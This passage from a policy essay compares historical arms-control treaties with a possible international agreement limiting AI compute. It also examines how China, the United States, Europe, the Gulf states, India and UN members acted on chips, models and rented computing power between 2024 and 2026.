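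A state with a weak chip industry could make the same mistake about compute by rejecting a fixed ratio as unfair, even though it would fall further behind without one. The same history gives it a reason to care about its share of factories as well as its share of chips.

Production capacity can also decline during an agreement. British firms lost skilled workers and equipment while the navy ordered few large ships, and by 1938 Britain was buying armour plate from Czechoslovakia to complete new warships. A long halt in chip production could similarly leave every member slower to rebuild than it expected when it signed.

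### Why the INF Treaty could require destruction

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction and continued to visit for another ten years.

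Both governments could accept this because they kept long-range missiles, submarines and bombers that could reach most of the same targets. Neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated. The treaty also did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems from the missiles it had to destroy.

The missiles had no civilian use either. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States, but the agreement also removed a serious threat to it. The American Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

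The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a type the treaty had forbidden. It could do this so soon because it already had a similar sea-launched missile. The United States had destroyed its banned missiles about three decades earlier, but it still had the skills and parts to make new ones because the treaty didn't cover them.

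A compute agreement could copy this only in part. States might agree to destroy a narrow type of equipment, such as the fast connections that join thousands of chips for one training run, if other hardware could still do their civilian work. They would have much more reason to refuse to destroy their general stock of AI chips, because they have no comparable substitute.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

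Any limit on AI chips would do more harm to the civilian economy than a limit on nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and a country can replace it with other sources, whereas many industries depend on AI chips.

Satellites may be a closer comparison than missiles because, like computing power, they have both military and civilian uses. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union held several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, and all of them failed. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the American government feared that close inspection would reveal sensitive military and commercial information.

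Compute also changes much faster than warships or centrifuges did. The Washington treaty was based on a 20-year life for battleships, and negotiators took eight years to extend its limits to all the smaller warships. The most common centrifuge in Iran's programme used a design from the 1970s. Belfield notes that countries took decades to build the international system for nuclear energy. AI chips and training methods improve substantially every year, so a compute agreement might need several major revisions in less time than diplomats once took to negotiate a single treaty.

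In the naval and INF treaties, governments agreed to dispose of their own weapons, whereas companies own most AI chips and could lobby to delay or weaken an agreement. During the talks on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The convention still took effect, so private ownership does not make an agreement impossible. Private ownership may even discourage secret cheating, because a government would need the help of company staff, who could report it. But a state could find that the chips it had counted as its reserve were in another country, or that their owner had rented them to someone else.

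The largest difference between AI and earlier weapons is that AI is easy to copy. A country that wants another bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, and one that wants another battleship needs years of work in a shipyard. Anyone who has a trained AI model can copy it in hours and needs only a few chips to run it. A state could therefore give up most of its chips and still have a dangerous capability, while rivals who had counted the chips believed it had none.

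## What states have done to secure compute since 2024

No government has had to decide how many chips to keep under a treaty. But since 2024 several have lost access to foreign chips, AI models or rented computing power, or had reason to fear losing it. Their responses are the closest available evidence of what they would want to protect. Official statements are weak evidence because they commit governments to little and are often opening positions in negotiations. Turning away useful chips, or spending public money on hardware that a country's companies could rent more cheaply, is stronger evidence, though a government may have several motives for doing so.

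### What China asked for

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Инструмент не для всех* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of using AI, while the Chinese wanted relief from American limits on chip exports. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), former Biden administration officials have said that the Chinese side made progress on safety conditional on rolling back those limits. That is one side's account of a private meeting, and China could ask for relief without giving anything up.

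The request was unsurprising. The United States had introduced the controls in October 2022 and later tightened them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Biden policy as "freeze-in-place", an attempt to build as wide a lead as possible by placing ever tighter limits on which American AI chips China could buy. When the same government proposed limiting AI, Chinese negotiators had reason to suspect another attempt to widen the American lead.

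In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, designed to comply with American export rules, contained hidden functions for tracking them or shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that they did. This is the most direct evidence of how China might react to chips that need a rival's permission to keep running. If its regulator distrusted an ordinary commercial product on these grounds, it would presumably distrust a chip with an off-switch that the United States helped to control.

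Chinese officials may have used the security questions to steer companies towards domestic chips just as the foreign ones were coming back. The United States had stopped H20 sales in April and decided to allow them again only about two weeks before the summons. Chinese officials published no evidence of a hidden function.

Chip controls had almost disappeared from talks between the United States and China by September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the United States had taken national-security export controls "off the table", and that nobody had raised them in that month's discussions of AI safety. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, said that China had become more confident in its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought that neither government could risk appearing to make concessions. But China still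 objected to the controls, and protested loudly when the United States announced new ones two months later.

### The chips that China kept out

China's chip purchases are better evidence of its demand for compute than its requests are. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which the United States had barred. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then replaced a presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The United States set this ratio alone, whereas the ratios in the naval treaties of the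 1920s were negotiated.

China then declined most of the H200s it could have imported legally. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so the chips in Hong Kong equalled roughly 600,000 H100s. That is nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

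Chinese companies wanted H200 chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for H200s in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but this reflected the Chinese government's choice more than the companies' preferences.

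Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

Chinese suppliers have taken over most of their home market. The research firm TrendForce expects Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers to capture nearly 80% of China's market for AI servers in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21% from 34% in 2025. Because the government has partly closed this market, the Chinese suppliers' share is weak evidence of how good their chips are. It also doesn't show how much computing power China has in total, and Huawei's expected output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

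Self-reliance, the usual explanation, accounts for only part of what China has done. On this view, China expects the United States to cut it off and is building a supply that no foreign government can stop. That explains its support for domestic chipmakers, but not why it would leave 600,000 finished chips in Hong Kong. Chips already in Chinese data centres keep working whatever the United States decides later, unless they contain the kind of remote control that the regulator asked about. If the government mainly wanted protection over the next few years, letting the chips in while also supporting its own industry would have served it better.

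Industrial policy explains the refusal better. Chinese chipmakers need customers to fund new factories and find faults in their products, but many of those customers would choose Nvidia if they could. CNA cites a report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, where the domestic alternatives are weakest, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Such a rule reserves a large market for Chinese manufacturers while hindering the country's leading AI developers as little as possible.

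China may also have been bargaining, though that alone would have given it little reason to spend so much on building up its own suppliers. Showing that it could do without the H200 made an American concession less valuable and perhaps improved China's chances of a better offer. Rhodium Group attributes the American reversal on the H20 partly to Trump's use of chips in bargaining and partly to Chinese leverage over goods such as critical raw materials.

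Chinese companies' use of chips abroad helps to show whether their government was acting from fear of a cut-off or to protect its home market. ChinaTalk estimates that the companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in clusters large enough to train advanced models, a third of all the compute that China could use for that purpose. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the American authorities returned the applications without acting on them. China's government apparently tolerated heavy reliance on American chips in the places where the United States could most easily cut them off. That is roughly what a government protecting its home market would do, whereas one driven only by fear of a cut-off would have brought the chips home.

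Fear of a cut-off probably still explains why China sacrifices so much for this industry. Governments protect many industries, but few make their leading companies go without the best available equipment during a technological race. The rented machines may also have been a stopgap until domestic production caught up, though if so, it ended sooner than the companies expected.

### The American rule of November 2026

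Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American export-control agency had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no hardware or software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of it under contracts of five to seven years.

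The agency issued a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*. For one chip, this measure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

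1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is about 330 for Nvidia's newer chips, according to Voice of America. On the assumptions used earlier for 16 unmonitored chips, 760 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a training run. So Chinese companies can still rent enough chips without a licence to train a moderately capable model, but far too few to keep up with the leading ones.

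Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule closes some obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Chips already installed abroad also need authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A customer with a seven-year contract could therefore lose its computing power with three months' notice.

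The rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design themselves, because it removes a procedure that let foreign factories certify that some of these chips needed no licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had paused shipments to companies including ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi. A country with its own chip designers can still depend on foreign factories, so a state that wanted a secure reserve would have to consider who made its chips as well as who designed them.

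How much compute China will lose depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of its most advanced computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore delay it by five or six months. The gap between the two countries' AI models should widen by less, because Chinese developers can learn from models that others have already built.

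The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the agency to change that. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this capacity is located, gets 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, it could cover much of the rented compute.

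American officials presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing export limits. But Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, attributed it to a scandal that had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump told reporters that his administration held "two different views", one friendlier towards China and one readier for confrontation. A week later, according to ChinaTalk, he successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which raised doubts about how firmly the administration would enforce the rule. The rule may therefore reflect a brief political opportunity more than a settled strategy, and a country that relies on rented chips can't plan around its supplier's domestic scandals.

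China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. China has strong countermeasures available, including controls on rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need.

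China's first actions were milder. On 18 November, Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought China most needed to stop further controls and should avoid wrecking a trade truce due to expire in January. This restraint could mean that losing rented compute matters less to China than its ministries claimed, or equally that China feared losing more.

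Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Several analysts were more optimistic in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They predicted that losing American chips would speed up the move to domestic ones, though one acknowledged that China still lacked the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China's largest contract chipmaker had raised its total monthly capacity by about 10% in a year, but most of that capacity is not for AI chips.

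### Agreements that leave the chips alone

The United States has restricted China's compute several times since 2024 and has never accepted a limit on its own compute. In September 2026, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The United States and China reached understandings that month and again in November, but these did not cover the quantity of chips.

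| Date | What happened | Limit on American compute | Limit on Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First AI talks, in Geneva | None | None |
| January 2026 | American rule allowing some H200 sales | None | Shipments capped at half of American sales |
| September 2026 | Joint channel for reporting AI incidents, and plans for a dialogue | None | None |
| 16 November 2026 | American rule on rented compute | None | Licence needed above about 760 H100s |
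| 19 November 2026 | Understanding that people must take part in major military decisions that use AI | None | None |

Bessent said after the November summit that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the two leaders could agree to it. The understanding limited how their armed forces would use AI without changing which country had more of it, and neither side had to let inspectors into a data centre.

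In May 2026, Anna Sytnik, a scholar at St Petersburg State University, told Kommersant that the United States and China might agree on technical measures such as emergency contacts and keeping the strongest models away from criminals. She thought controls on computing clusters, chip supplies or training thresholds were less realistic, because the United States could see them as a limit on its technological lead and China could see them as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent in the name of safety.

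Both objections are about relative position. They would apply even to an agreement that was certain to last, so the two countries' reluctance can't show that they are holding back because they fear a collapse. Bessent said in May that the United States could seek an understanding with China because American companies were winning, so he would presumably want terms that kept them ahead.

The evidence is also limited in a more basic way, because nobody has offered the United States or China an agreement in which both would limit their compute and could verify each other's compliance. American export controls take something from China and give it nothing in return, so China would resist them even if it were willing to accept a mutual limit. Its behaviour is good evidence that states protect themselves against being cut off by a rival, but one can only guess how much of that protection China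 would give up if the United States gave up something comparable.

American conduct better illustrates what a state does when it controls someone else's access to compute. Although the trade truce was still in force, the United States closed a route that its own guidance had permitted, less than two months after a friendly summit and three days before another. Any government asked to accept joint control over its chips, or to put its reserve in a foreign data centre, would have this example to consider.

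### Losing a model and losing a chip

Allies can be cut off too. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to the newest models from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. The decision took about 24 hours, according to a discussion on ChinaTalk. Shortly before, the administration had issued an executive order on AI that was looser than expected. Chris McGuire, one of the participants in the discussion, thought Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, had changed the government's attitude to AI over the previous few months.

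Customers who lost these models still had any chips they owned. They could switch to an older model, a competitor's service or a model that anyone may download, probably losing some quality and some weeks of work. A customer who loses chips cannot switch in this way, because every substitute model also needs hardware. But a foreign government can withdraw a model overnight, while chips already in a country's data centres usually keep running for years after new supplies stop.

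A state therefore needs different protection against each loss. Most countries could afford downloaded models and enough chips to run them, which would keep hospitals and ministries working after a suspension like the one in June. Only a few could afford to replace the leading models, which would take far more chips, along with researchers and data. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the hardware behind the GPT-4-based ChatGPT of 2023 at roughly 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030.

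Even access to downloadable models is not guaranteed. In July 2026, China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* relayed a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models. Such a rule could not take back models that foreign users had already downloaded, but it could deny them newer versions, and the models they had would soon be outdated.

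Private firms seem to spend little on securing an independent supply. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a developer chooses, Chinese models handled 45% of American companies' usage by 7 July 2026, up from 11.5% at the start of the year. One website is a poor sample of the market, and Chinese models can run on American servers, so using them doesn't always mean relying on Chinese computing power. But these companies were apparently choosing on price and quality during a year of open rivalry between the two countries. Chinese companies likewise kept ordering Nvidia's chips against their government's wishes. A firm that pays more for an independent supply bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country, so governments that want independence have to pay for it or require it.

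European governments have mostly chosen to fund more computing capacity. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and the Commission had already announced a €20 billion fund to help build them. The plan also aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, recommended expanding the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. It distinguished between compute that the public sector owns or allocates, compute that private companies run in Britain, and compute that partners provide from abroad. This distinction could help a government judge which machines it could count on in a crisis.

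Both plans predate the June suspension by more than a year, so they can't be reactions to it. Economic growth and scientific research were at least as prominent among their aims as independence. The scale is also modest. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100, that would be about 3% of the computing power the world already had in January 2026, though newer chips are several times faster.

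The machines would also run mainly on American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan. Public ownership would let a European government decide who used the machines during a shortage, and no foreign cloud company could switch them off. But it would not secure replacement chips, because Europe is acquiring chips without the capacity to make more.

### Countries that want access in the first place

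The Gulf states have accepted dependence on the United States in exchange for large amounts of compute. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about half of what all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. In November 2025, the US government authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security requirements. The UAE made a similar choice when it gave up uranium enrichment and agreed to import its reactor fuel. For a rich country with no chip industry, a reliable relationship with the supplier may be the best available protection against losing access, though it works only as long as the supplier stays friendly.

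In March 2024, the Indian government approved a programme that subsidises time on AI chips for Indian researchers and start-ups. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips for less than a dollar an hour each. When India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, it made wider access to AI resources, including computing power, one of the main themes. India was asking for a larger share of compute, whereas proposals to limit AI mostly concern how to restrain the countries that already have a large share.

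Poorer countries have made similar requests at the United Nations. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. That September, an advisory body to the secretary-general reported that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters suitable for training big AI models was in a developing country. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted the same month, asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways of financing AI capacity in developing countries. None of these texts obliges anyone to supply chips, but they suggest that an agreement offering a quota of compute, or the newest chips as a reward for joining, would appeal to many governments that have little to lose if it fails.

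Hosting data centres does not necessarily give a country control over them, as a new American rule showed in November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials thought traders there might pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to wait for US approval.
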